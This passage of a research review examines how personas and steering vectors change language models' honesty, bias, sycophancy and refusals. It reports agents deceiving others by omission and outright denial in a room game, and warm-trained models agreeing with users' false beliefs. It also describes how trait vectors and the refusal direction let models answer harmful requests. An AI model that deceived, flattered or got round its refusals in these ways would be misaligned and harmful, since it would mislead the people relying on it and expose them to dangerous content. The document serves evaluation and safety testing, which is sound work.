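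Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times. Under the researchers' broad definition, 6% of runs were deceptive for GPT-5.6 Terra, 90% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The agents mostly proposed the death room to someone else or kept quiet while others headed for it. The researchers classed only one of the 392 runs as a false statement about a room's safety or about what the agent knew.

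The researchers then told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was. Deception, broadly defined, fell sharply in six of the eight models, to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18% for Claude Opus 5. But the number of runs classed as false statements, a narrower definition of deception, rose from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing the location when others asked.

The informed agent was told that its knowledge was secret, and every agent was told to maximize its score, so some of the silence may come from following instructions. A dark persona can't raise a rate that is already 100%, so testers need scenarios in which the unmodified model only sometimes deceives. They should also report lies and omissions separately.

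### Steering towards honesty

Vectors can also make models more honest. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave Qwen3 14B agents tasks that they couldn't complete, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing. Nothing in the instructions encouraged deception. An honest agent reports the problem, while a deceptive one might invent the file's contents and present the task as finished.

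The researchers collected 750 honest and 750 deceptive runs and recorded the activations from before the agent acted honestly or deceptively. They used these activations to train a deception detector and computed an honesty vector from the average difference between the two groups. Like the vectors that changed risky choices, the honesty vector came from the model's own behaviour instead of a description. During new runs, they added the vector only when the detector predicted deception.

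The share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. The test set contained 250 honest and 250 deceptive runs by design, so 50% isn't the rate at which these agents normally deceive. The detector flagged 264 runs:

| Outcome without steering | Runs flagged | Honest with steering | Deceptive with steering | Unusable with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

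Steering therefore made 121 deceptive runs honest and 13 honest runs deceptive, or 48.4% of the deceptive runs in the test and 5.2% of the honest ones. At these rates, steering increases the total number of honest runs only if more than about 10% of runs are deceptive without it. If only 5% of an agent's runs were deceptive, 1,000 runs would include 50 deceptive and 950 honest ones. Steering would then make about 24 deceptive runs honest and about 49 honest runs deceptive.

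The 13 spoiled runs also suggest that part of the effect may come from disturbing the model, which could change the outcome in either direction. Li and colleagues don't report a random-direction control. In Luikham's tests, random vectors had a much smaller effect than deception vectors, but not a negligible one.

Casey and colleagues got a larger improvement in their room game. They steered Qwen3.6 27B with an existing honesty vector, using a method that moves selected activations to a chosen point along the vector instead of always adding the same amount. Without steering, the model deceived in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 67%, 35%, 4% and 0% at four increasing steering strengths. At the highest strength, the model was honest in 92% of runs and mixed honest and deceptive behaviour in the rest.

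The study has no random-direction control either, but a random disturbance is unlikely to make an agent identify the dangerous room and repeatedly warn the others. Training the model to be honest worked almost as well, and the model was deceptive in 6% of runs.

The agent was worse off when it was more honest. It had a food room to itself in 80% of runs without steering, but in 27% at the highest strength. Casey and colleagues think this happened because the agent shared the information, though they can't rule out that steering made it less capable. They limited the length of the agent's private notes each turn, which may have hidden some damage. When they lifted the limit in test replays, the notes became more repetitive as steering grew stronger.

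### Why a persona complicates lie detection

Many lie detectors for language models rely on truth probes, which researchers train on statements known to be true or false. If a probe indicates "false" while the model asserts something, the model may be lying.

A persona makes that signal ambiguous. When a model playing Aristotle writes that the Sun orbits the Earth, the persona might change only the output, while the activations still represent the statement as false. Or it might change the activations too, so that the probe classifies the statement as true. *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests which of these happens.

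The test compares two kinds of statement on the same topic, both false by modern knowledge, only one of which the historical figure would have believed. For Aristotle, the pair could be "the Sun orbits the Earth" and "the Earth orbits the Moon". Since both are false, a probe that tracks only the truth should give them similar scores. If the probe scores the statement Aristotle believed as more true once the model adopts the persona, the persona has changed something that the probe measures as truth.

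According to *When role playing do models believe what they say*, a forum post about the experiment, the researchers induced the personas in four ways, from light to heavy. The range matters because a line in a prompt and a trained-in personality might affect the activations differently. They also ran behavioural tests of how deeply the model held a belief, so that the conclusion wouldn't depend on the probe alone. As a comparison, they used 13 sets of 200 statements, mostly on controversial topics, to test models that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow harmful data.

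If a persona leaves the model's truth signal intact, a probe will flag harmless fiction, because false lines spoken in character look like lies. If the persona shifts the signal, the probe may miss a model that misleads a real user while in character. That model could still answer correctly without the persona, so it would be deceiving the user under the definition used for testing, even though its activations showed no conflict.

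*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) rebuilt vectors for traits such as assertiveness while the model played different characters, and found that each trait's vector depended substantially on the character. How well probes worked and how steering changed behaviour varied with these differences. Researchers usually build vectors from the default assistant, so lie detectors and honesty vectors may work less well once an operator adds a persona.

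A tester therefore has to check either one again with the persona in place before relying on it. For a truth probe, the check should include true statements the character would deny and false ones it would believe, because the probe's errors on these could easily be mistaken for signs that the model is lying or being honest.

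## Checking whether the model becomes more biased

A model can give skewed answers without deceiving anyone. It might do worse on exam questions when it plays a member of some social group, recommend surgery sooner when it plays a domineering doctor, or agree with a mistaken user because its developers trained it to be warm. Bias here means a systematic shift in one direction, as distinct from noise, which is scatter among answers to the same question. A persona can increase one while reducing the other, so a tester has to measure both.

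The basic method is a swap test: change only the persona, keep the question and the facts the same, and compare the answers.

### Playing a member of a group

The best-known swap test, *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), gave 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5. They covered race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and included "a Religious person" and "a lifelong Republican". As each persona, the model answered questions from 24 datasets on subjects including maths, law, medicine and programming. The researchers averaged nine runs for each pairing of persona and dataset, three with each of three wordings of the instruction. They compared the results with those of a persona described only as "Human", which scored about the same as no persona.

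Of these personas, 80% lost accuracy on at least one dataset. This is a lenient standard, because with 24 comparisons, a persona could show one significant drop by chance. But the largest effects are too consistent to be luck. The physically disabled persona did worse than the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets, and its scores were on average 33% lower in relative terms, so a score of 60% would fall to about 40%. The religious persona's accuracy on college chemistry was 69% lower than the "Human" persona's. The man, woman and Caucasian personas had no significant drop overall.

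Refusals to answer made up 58% of the physically disabled persona's errors. The model would write, for example, that its disability prevented it from doing the maths. Yet when Gupta and colleagues asked it directly, it answered that disability has nothing to do with mathematical ability. A questionnaire about prejudice would therefore not have detected the problem. Telling the model not to make stereotypical assumptions didn't fix it.

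One of the three instructions told the model to mirror the persona's "knowledge and abilities", which invites it to guess how able such a person is. This may have enlarged the effect, but it doesn't justify the model's guesses. When given the physically disabled persona, the model lost 64% of its accuracy on high school world history.

By the same count, the bias affected every persona tested on the November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, 80% of personas on Llama 2 70B and 42% on GPT-4 Turbo. Later researchers used different questions and personas, so their results only indirectly indicate how newer models would do on this test.

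The results are mixed. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), accuracy on graduate-level science questions stayed fairly stable across personas. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the accuracy gap between the best and worst gender personas was 2.2%, compared with a gap of 10.8% on a measure of trustworthiness. The researchers think the bias in their other experiments came from how agents with different personas interacted.

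*Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4o's predictions about drug safety with 25 sociodemographic personas. The model sometimes gave a persona's identity as the reason for its answer. For many personas, accuracy rose when the researchers excluded those cases, though some differences between personas remained. The excluded cases may have been harder, so the rise doesn't prove that identity caused the errors. Running the same cases without a persona would show whether it did.

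Gaps between groups may have causes other than stereotypes. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that persona effects on multiple-choice accuracy were unstable across experimental settings, and that this instability can produce patterns that resemble bias. A low maths score for a Hispanic persona might therefore match a human prejudice only by coincidence. This is plausible, since even a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy in tests by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The user gets a worse answer either way, but the remedy may depend on the cause.

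### A more consistent and more biased chair

A swap test can show whether a persona biases decisions, even when they have no answer key. In the hospital simulation described earlier, Bai and colleagues ran each of the 20 cases three times under each persona, so they could also see whether a persona made the chair's decisions more consistent. Consistency matters because some clinical AI systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability.

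| Chair | Decides to operate now | All three runs agree | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The autocratic and avoidant personas made the chair much more consistent than it was with no persona, but mainly by pushing nearly every case towards the same decision. The autocratic chair decided to operate now in 56 of its 60 runs, or 93.3%. If each run had drawn its decision at random at that rate, all three runs of a case would have agreed about 81% of the time (0.933³ ≈ 0.81). They agreed 85% of the time, which is barely higher. Fleiss's kappa corrects for chance agreement (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), and neither persona raised it.

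The personas had a large effect on the chair's decisions. The autocratic persona made immediate surgery more common in 13 of the 20 cases and less common in none. The avoidant persona made it less common in 17 and more common in none. Both personas mostly changed the timing of surgery. The autocratic chair and the chair with no persona always planned surgery eventually, and the avoidant chair did so in 88% of runs. The number of tests ordered per run was 2.8 with no persona, 0.7 with the autocratic persona and 5.1 with the avoidant one. The effects were similar when GPT-5.6 Terra played the chair and deputy on ten of the cases, where the autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery by 30 percentage points and the avoidant persona lowered it by 50.

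Bai and colleagues measured bias by comparison with the chair that had no persona, and no clinician graded the decisions. That chair may choose to operate too readily or too rarely, so we can't tell from the experiment which chair's decisions were closest to right.

One case shows that the chair can make the same decision every time without weighing all the evidence, so agreement between runs is a poor substitute for grading the decisions. A 75-year-old man had been losing his balance and walking worse for two years. Scans showed pressure on the spinal cord in his neck and signs of hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can cause the same symptoms. Without a persona, the chair reached three different decisions in three runs: surgery, conservative care and more tests. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation all three times and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The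 patient's real doctors performed that operation first, but his walking kept getting worse. After a later test pointed to hydrocephalus, they put in a shunt to drain the fluid. One patient's outcome doesn't prove that operating was wrong.

### Why less variation can mean more error

The harm from reducing noise while adding bias is easiest to see when the right answer is known. Suppose an insurer asks a model to estimate a repair bill five times from the same file, first with no persona and then as a cautious assessor. The actual bill comes to $11,000. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

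| Persona | Estimates | Average | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7, 9, 10, 11, 13 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Cautious assessor | 13, 14, 14, 14, 15 | 14 | 0.6 | 9.4 |

The persona cuts the standard deviation by about two thirds, but it moves the average estimate from $1,000 too low to $3,000 too high. Mean squared error equals the square of the average's error plus the square of the standard deviation. With amounts in thousands of dollars, it is 1² + 2² = 5 without the persona and 3² + 0.4 = 9.4 with it, so the more consistent estimates are worse overall.

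The insurer could reduce the noise by running the model many times and averaging the results. That wouldn't help with the cautious assessor, whose average would stay close to $14,000 however many times it ran.

### Choosing whom to work with

Personas can also bias how a model judges other agents. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 act as a host that picks one of six agents as its partner for a task. Five were each described as high in one Big Five trait, and the sixth as balanced. The researchers told the model that all six were identical in capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost.

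In 150 trials, hosts without a personality picked the conscientious candidate 68.7% of the time, the open one 22.0% and the neurotic one 9.3%. They never picked the other three. The open candidate won every creative task, and the conscientious one won at least 90% of the trials in planning, problem solving and summarizing information. Most of the neurotic candidate's wins were in analytical work, where hosts cited its habit of checking for mistakes.

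Whether this counts as bias is debatable. The hosts had to choose someone, and the candidates differed only in their descriptions, which included information about work habits. The conscientious candidate "reliably finishes what it starts", while the agreeable one was reluctant to disagree even when disagreeing might be useful. Wang and colleagues contrast the agreeable candidate's record (no wins in all 375 trials) with a 2006 analysis that linked agreeableness to better performance in human teams. But a 2024 update found a much weaker link, and the study didn't test how well any of the chosen partners performed. A more revealing experiment would give the agreeable candidate a better track record and see whether hosts still avoided it.

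In the other 225 trials, the host also had one of the five personalities. People tend to seek out others like themselves, but these hosts picked a partner with their own personality in only 11.1% of trials. The researchers compare this with the 16.7% expected from random choice. A better comparison is 20%, the rate expected if these hosts had picked each type as often as hosts without a personality did. Most of the difference comes from the conscientious hosts, who picked a conscientious partner 13 times in 45, compared with about 31 at the ordinary rate. They usually explained that an imaginative or watchful partner would add something they lacked. Giving the host a personality therefore changed how it judged identical candidates, although the study covers only one model.

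### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

People often reason towards a conclusion they already favour, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. A model with a political persona might do the same when evidence conflicts with its character's views. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of political motivated reasoning with ten models from five families, all without personas. The models didn't appear to reproduce the human pattern. They could still be biased in other ways, so a tester needs to compare results with and without the persona. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether demographic or personality prompts cause motivated reasoning in models.

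One way to check for bias is to give the model two tables with the same numbers but swapped labels. For example, one table might show that crime fell more in cities that banned handguns, and the other that it fell more in cities without a ban. The arithmetic is equally hard in both. Suppose a model with a persona opposed to the ban reads the table correctly in 90% of runs when the figures count against the ban, but in only 60% when they support it. If the model without a persona reads both tables equally well, the persona's politics have affected how the model reads the numbers.

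The persona's overall accuracy is 75%, which might be no lower than the model's usual score. A tester who looked only at that average would miss the bias. A persona that was careless but not biased would lose about the same amount of accuracy on each table.

### Warmth and agreement with the user

Training a model to sound friendly can unintentionally push it towards flattery, much as the sycophancy vector described earlier does by design. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on GPT-4o and four open models. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They trained each model on the rewritten responses, then compared it with the original on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

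The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The table shows how many percentage points higher the warm models' error rates were.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a false belief about the answer | 11.0 |
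| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Without added remarks, the error rate rose most on medical questions (8.6 percentage points) and least on trivia (4.9). The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tasks without added remarks. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), reports this range as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, which would be a relative increase. The paper's own average for the relative increase is about 60%.

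Only part of the loss comes from agreeing with the user. In the analysis of false beliefs, the gap between the warm and original models was about 7 points when the user expressed no belief or emotion and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Agreement can explain the extra 4 points or so, but not the 7 that appear when the user states no belief. The press release gives an example of each case. When a user claimed that Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the warm model supported the claim and the original model corrected it. When a user asked whether the moon landings were real, the warm model replied that opinions differ.

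Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth was responsible:

- **General ability.** The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- **Length.** Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
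- **Cold training.** The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so training on restyled conversations doesn't by itself cause the loss.
- **Prompting.** A system prompt that asked for warmth had smaller and less consistent effects. When users stated false beliefs, though, it still cost Qwen 32B up to 14 points of accuracy and Llama 70B up to 12.

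The controls leave open the possibility that the rewriting softened some corrections as well as the tone, which would have taught the models to be vague about facts. The researchers checked 50 of the rewritten messages. The cold versions don't rule out this explanation, because a blunt rewrite is unlikely to soften a correction. The prompting results help address the concern because they involved no rewritten data.

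The current version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), made the stronger claim in its title and trained only two models to be cold. After the researchers added GPT-4o, the share of conditions in which cold models made significantly fewer errors than warm ones fell from around 90% to 79%, but the main result hardly changed. All five models date from 2024, and companies may now use training that rewards accuracy along with warmth, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain.

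### Running a swap test

These studies suggest that a swap test for a particular persona should start by holding constant everything the model will base its answer on. This is harder with agents, because an agent with a persona may look up different documents or ask different questions, and so base its decision on different evidence. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the case reports once and replaying them word for word. Finding out whether the persona also affects the search for evidence requires a separate test.

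The tester also has to choose what to vary besides the persona. For group bias, the tester swaps the group and includes arbitrary personas to measure how much any label matters. For a tilted outlook, the tester also reverses which side the evidence supports. For agreement with users, each question needs three versions, in which the user states no belief, a false belief or a true belief. A model that agrees too readily should be more accurate than usual when the user is right and less accurate when the user is wrong. But a model that has simply become less accurate should do worse even when the user states no belief.

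The tester then needs to run each version several times. For each case, the tester subtracts the average answer without the persona from the average answer with it. The mean of these differences is the shift. The spread is the standard deviation among runs of the same case, averaged over all cases. Pooling all the answers first would mix noise with legitimate differences between cases. For yes-or-no decisions, the tester can report how often runs agree, alongside the agreement expected by chance.

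It also helps to check whether the decisions still depend on the facts. The autocratic chair operated far more often than the chair with no persona. It hesitated on only three cases, and the chair with no persona had never operated immediately on any of them. The persona seems to have lowered the threshold for surgery without making the chair ignore differences between patients. A chair that operated on everyone would have had an even smaller spread, but its decisions would have been useless.

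### When bias is the aim

Sometimes people want a persona to be biased because one that always reasoned well would be inaccurate. For example, a researcher's simulated voters should misread evidence as real voters do, and a bigot in a novel shouldn't be fair-minded.

A persona meant to simulate people has to match real people, and a stereotype may not. Gupta and colleagues argue that there is no justifiable reason for any of their 19 personas to score lower on any of the datasets. If a model fails history questions because its character is physically disabled, it is both biased and inaccurate as a simulation.

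The evidence that models simulate groups accurately is weak. In *SocioBench* (2025), models played respondents to sociological surveys, and the best open model with around 70 billion parameters chose the real respondent's answer 38.5% of the time. People with the same background give different answers, so no model could score close to 100%. But accuracy was generally lower for African respondents than for those from Europe, North America and Oceania, so models probably simulate some groups less accurately than others.

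*Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) compared models' answers with those of people from several demographic groups. The persona whose answers best matched a group's was often not that group's own, and answers hardly differed between personas. The models also matched some groups better than others, whichever persona they had. A researcher could easily mistake a model's default answers for the views of the group it was playing.

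Simulations can also misrepresent how much the members of a group differ. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) cites earlier work in which models reduced the diversity of the groups they portrayed, particularly marginalized ones. If half of a group strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, a persona that always answers neutrally matches the group's average but doesn't reflect any member's view.

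Even an accurate simulation can be harmful outside the study it was made for. A persona that reproduces how anxious patients misjudge a drug's risks could help a company test its leaflets, but it would be dangerous in an assistant that tells patients whether to take the drug.

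## Checking whether refusals of harmful requests hold

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for usable advice on laundering money, even if the answer would be accurate, honest and unbiased. A persona can make a model less likely to refuse, even if the operator only wanted a tidier or livelier assistant. A persona that is safe when given as a prompt may also be unsafe when applied as a vector.

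### How a harmless trait can weaken refusals

The meaning of a prompt can weaken refusals. If the prompt describes a careless character, the model tends to write what that character would write, and a careless character wouldn't stop to ask whether to help. For example, Fitz and colleagues used a prompt describing a careless character, and it lowered safety scores.

A vector can have this effect without any such suggestion. *Steering Externalities* (2026), which studied vectors built from harmless data, offers an explanation that relies on a hypothesis about safety training. Under this hypothesis, the first few words of a reply largely determine whether it will be a refusal, because the model continues the way it began. Steering changes word probabilities from the first word on. If it makes the usual opening of a refusal less likely and a helpful opening more likely, the model may answer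 a request it would otherwise have refused.

*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark run on models including Llama 3.1 8B, found that every steering method it tested often changed safety-related behaviours other than the intended one.

### The same personas as prompts and as vectors

*Persona Non Grata*, an April 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University and Fujitsu Research, compared the two methods on 25 Big Five personas. Ten personas set one trait high or low, ten combined several traits, four represented the Dark Triad, and one was neutral. The researchers applied the personas with a short system prompt, with the same prompt plus five harmless example dialogues, and by steering with the sum of the vectors for each persona's traits. They sent about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, fraud, hacking and violence. A safety classifier labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

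The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. The neutral column is for a prompt that describes a balanced, helpful assistant, and the other columns are averages over the remaining 24 personas.

| Model | Neutral | System prompt | Prompt with examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 | 17.3 | 5.9 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.7 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 2.8 | 25.2 | 22.5 | 9.4 |
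| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.3 | 28.9 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

Steering was by far the more dangerous method on Llama, but system prompts were more dangerous on the other three models. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that steering weakened safeguards significantly more than prompting did, though it varied the user's persona rather than the model's. The newer results suggest that neither method is always worse.

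Gemma's average rate under steering was almost the same as its neutral rate, and every steered persona stayed between 9.5% and 11.7%. The researchers conclude that the safeguards of Gemma and the larger Qwen model are robust to steering. But the vectors may have been too weak to affect these models. The researchers used the same steering strength on all four models, although activations differ in size from model to model, and they checked only on Llama that steering produced a personality as strong as the prompt's. A vector strong enough to change Gemma's personality noticeably might also weaken its refusals.

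Under system prompts, the personas ranked similarly on all four models, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Low conscientiousness was among the more dangerous traits, with 35% to 47% unsafe answers, and high agreeableness was among the safer ones, with 3% to 10%.

Even with prompts, a persona's separate traits don't fully predict how safe it will be. On Gemma, the rate was 12.3% for a conscientious and agreeable persona and 14.5% for a persona low in neuroticism, but 47.8% for a persona with all three traits. The other models show a similar jump, which the researchers don't explain.

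### A safe prompt and an unsafe vector

The conscientious, agreeable persona was among the safest on Llama under a system prompt, with 3.7% unsafe answers. With examples added, it was the safest of all (0.3%). When the researchers steered Llama towards the same two traits, 81.8% of its answers were unsafe, the highest rate for any persona, including those based on the Dark Triad. The rate rose in all eight areas and reached 100% for requests about violence. A company that tested only prompts could easily choose this persona as a safe one to build into a vector.

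Some personas became safer under steering. The rate fell from 41.4% to 29.5% for low conscientiousness and from 31.3% to 8.7% for high neuroticism. Over all 24 personas, the rank correlation between prompting and steering was −0.37, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.07). On Llama, therefore, neither the prompt ranking nor its reverse reliably predicts how personas rank under steering.

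The reversal doesn't seem to happen because steering gave the model a stronger personality than the prompts did. The researchers had Llama answer 50 everyday questions with three of the personas, and another model rated how strongly the answers showed the intended traits. The steering strength that best matched the prompts was the one they had already used. The reversal also persisted under weaker steering. At the lowest strength, five personas averaged only 11.3% unsafe answers, but their ranking by unsafe answers was still nearly the opposite of their ranking under prompts.

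These checks make an exaggerated personality an unlikely cause. However, steering and prompting matched least closely for the conscientious, agreeable persona, where they differed by 0.41 points on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.13 for the other two. A prompt and a vector can also make everyday answers sound equally conscientious while changing the model's activations by very different amounts, and the matching didn't equalise those amounts.

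The researchers repeated part of the study on two reasoning models with 32 billion weights. Under system prompts, the rates of unsafe answers were 21.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 23.3% for QwQ, so written reasoning didn't prevent them. Under stronger steering, the conscientious, agreeable persona was again the worst on the DeepSeek model, at 60.0%, while a Dark Triad persona reached 25.6%. On QwQ, the overall rate was 9.3% and differed little between personas. QwQ's reasoning more often contained mentions of a safety policy or self-corrections, but the researchers counted these by matching phrases, so the link to safety is tentative.

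The DeepSeek model also gave unsafe answers 28.8% of the time with the neutral persona, which the researchers attribute to the stronger steering. But the neutral persona has every trait at a medium level, so there is no trait vector to add, and 28.8% may just be the model's usual rate. In that case, steering with the other personas, which averaged 21.7%, made the model slightly safer overall.

### The refusal direction

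The researchers explain the reversal by the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. This direction is calculated much like a personality vector, by subtracting a model's average activations for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it refuse. A personality vector that points partly the opposite way should therefore make refusals less likely, whatever the trait means in ordinary language.

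For each trait, the table gives the cosine similarity between Llama's trait vector and its refusal direction, and the percentage of unsafe answers when the researchers steered the model towards each end of the trait. Steering towards the low end reverses the sign of the similarity.

| Trait | Similarity to refusal direction | Unsafe when steered high | Unsafe when steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2 | 29.5 |
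| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3 | 45.3 |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0 | 40.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0 | 62.5 |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7 | 62.5 |

The similarities are small, but most are several times larger than the roughly 0.016 expected for unrelated directions in a model of this size. For every trait except extraversion, whose similarity is close to zero, steering towards the end of the trait that points away from the refusal direction produced more unsafe answers than steering towards the other end.

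This account doesn't explain why nearly all the rates are so high. Steering towards low conscientiousness produced a rate of 29.5%, compared with 3.3% for the neutral prompt, even though it moves the activations towards refusal and so should make Llama at least as safe. The ten rates average about 53%, which suggests that even a trait vector unrelated to the refusal direction would make Llama much less safe. Combining low conscientiousness with high neuroticism produced a rate of 73.8%, although both point towards refusal and the combination should be especially safe. The researchers describe the account as partial and specific to Llama.

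Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found what looks like much stronger support. They tested vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness on six models. Similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how the vectors affected safety in five of the models, but 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. What a behaviour means to people was a poor guide to how its vector would affect safety. For example, steering towards hostility to LGBTQ people generally made the models refuse more.

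However, Li and colleagues measured each vector's effect as the difference between adding it and subtracting it. Any damage that adding and subtracting both cause cancels out, so the 85% covers only the part of the effect that depends on the vector's direction. The figures also come from harmful requests that included a known trick for avoiding refusals. On requests without the trick, steering changed the rate of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points in most cases.

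If the refusal direction were the whole explanation, removing it from a steering vector should restore the refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tested this with vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (accepting correction by people). They averaged over several kinds of disguised harmful request:

| Unsafe answers (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
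|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.5 | 24.5 | 9.0 |
| Original vector | 12.5 | 35.0 | 26.8 |
| Refusal direction removed | 10.8 | 33.6 | 18.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 2.3 | 15.7 | 7.5 |

Removing the refusal direction undid less than a sixth of the damage on Llama and the smaller Qwen model, and a little under half on the larger Qwen model. The learned direction was optimised so that removing it would restore refusals of harmful requests while preserving the intended behaviour and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. Removing it undid nearly all the damage, with little loss of the behaviour. Li and Kasneci conclude that the part of a vector that harms safety is largely separate from the part that produces the behaviour.

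That conclusion is encouraging but uncertain, because both Qwen models ended up safer than they were without steering. The optimisation rewarded any increase in refusals of harmful requests, so the learned correction may push the models towards refusing as well as remove something harmful. The result may also not extend to Big Five vectors, which the study didn't test.

### Whether random directions do the same

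The high rates at both ends of most traits suggest that part of the damage has little to do with personality. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) tested steering in random directions on several families of models. In one version of the abstract, this raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. The version on the ICLR conference site gives a range of 1% to 13%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

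*Persona Non Grata* does not include a control with random steering directions. Llama's 81.8% is far above either range, but the two studies differ in models, requests and steering, so the gap is not a measure of how much of the damage is due to the traits.

The researchers gave every trait vector the same length and added them, so personas with several traits were usually steered more strongly. For example, the combined vector for the conscientious, agreeable persona is about 1.7 times as long as a single trait vector, based on the published similarity between its two trait vectors. On Llama, the ten single-trait personas averaged 53% unsafe answers and the other 14 averaged 68%. A control would therefore need random vectors of the same length as each persona's combined vector.

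Even if the persona weakened refusals much more than random vectors did, conscientiousness in the ordinary sense might not be the cause. Writing that shows conscientiousness and agreeableness often carries out a request thoroughly, so the persona's vector may partly represent compliance. The researchers suggest that it strengthens the model's general tendency to comply and help. A vector built from responses that follow or ignore harmless instructions would be a useful comparison. If it weakened refusals as much as the persona did, compliance would be a better explanation than personality.

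Scoring could also affect the comparison. The classifier labelled some incoherent text unsafe, mostly from Dark Triad personas under strong steering. The researchers say the conscientious persona's unsafe answers were coherent, but random vectors might produce more garbled ones. Three people who labelled 100 answers agreed well with one another, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with the classifier. People would need to check a sample of the answers labelled unsafe in each condition.

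### Traits that only some models guard

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) examined two models for 53 traits, including bedside manner, teaching style and the working habits of AI agents. They called a trait natural if the model already showed it strongly, steerable if steering brought it out, and intractable if the standard method couldn't produce a useful effect.

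"Evil" was a steerable trait in Qwen3 8B, but the standard method failed in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil example answers needed to build the vector. Of 19 general traits, including evil, 16 were steerable in Qwen and three were natural. In gpt-oss-20b, seven were steerable, seven were natural and four were intractable, with evil counted separately. Developers can't assume that if one model resists a trait, another will resist it at all.

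A failed attempt to build a vector also doesn't show that a model is safe. Zeng and colleagues eventually steered gpt-oss-20b towards evil. The model still refused some requests in its written reasoning, which turned from harmful content back to the safety rules. This is consistent with the pattern in QwQ, where more frequent references to policy accompanied fewer unsafe answers.

The audit scored how strongly answers showed a trait, not whether they were safe, so it shows which traits steering can bring out but not how often a steered model grants harmful requests. It had no random-direction control, and gpt-oss-20b judged both its own answers and Qwen's. The two models also differ in size and developer, so safety training alone may not explain the contrast between them.

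### Testing both methods

Testing only prompts would have missed the most dangerous personas on Llama, and testing only steering would have missed most of the danger on Gemma and Qwen. Developers who release a model's weights need to test both, because anyone who downloads the weights can use either method. An operator who only writes prompts for a commercial model can test only prompts. An operator who steers a model has to test the vector on that exact model, with the system prompt it will use.

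The comparison should include the model with no persona, with the persona prompt, with the persona vector, with both, and with several random vectors of the same length as the persona vector. It also needs harmless requests that sound risky, such as how to kill a computer process, because otherwise a persona that refused everything would get a perfect score. If the operator plans to use a safeguard such as activation capping, which limits how far steering or conversation can shift the activations, the test should include a run with that safeguard on.

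The results apply only to the trait levels and kinds of conversation tested. *Persona Non Grata* used extreme traits and single requests, so a milder persona might do less harm, and a long conversation might expose failures that single requests don't.

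## Watching and limiting personality shifts in use

A persona that passes every test before release can still change afterwards because operators edit prompts, developers train the model further, and users start conversations that testers didn't anticipate. People's options for monitoring and limiting these changes depend on how much of the model they can access.

### Who can use each method

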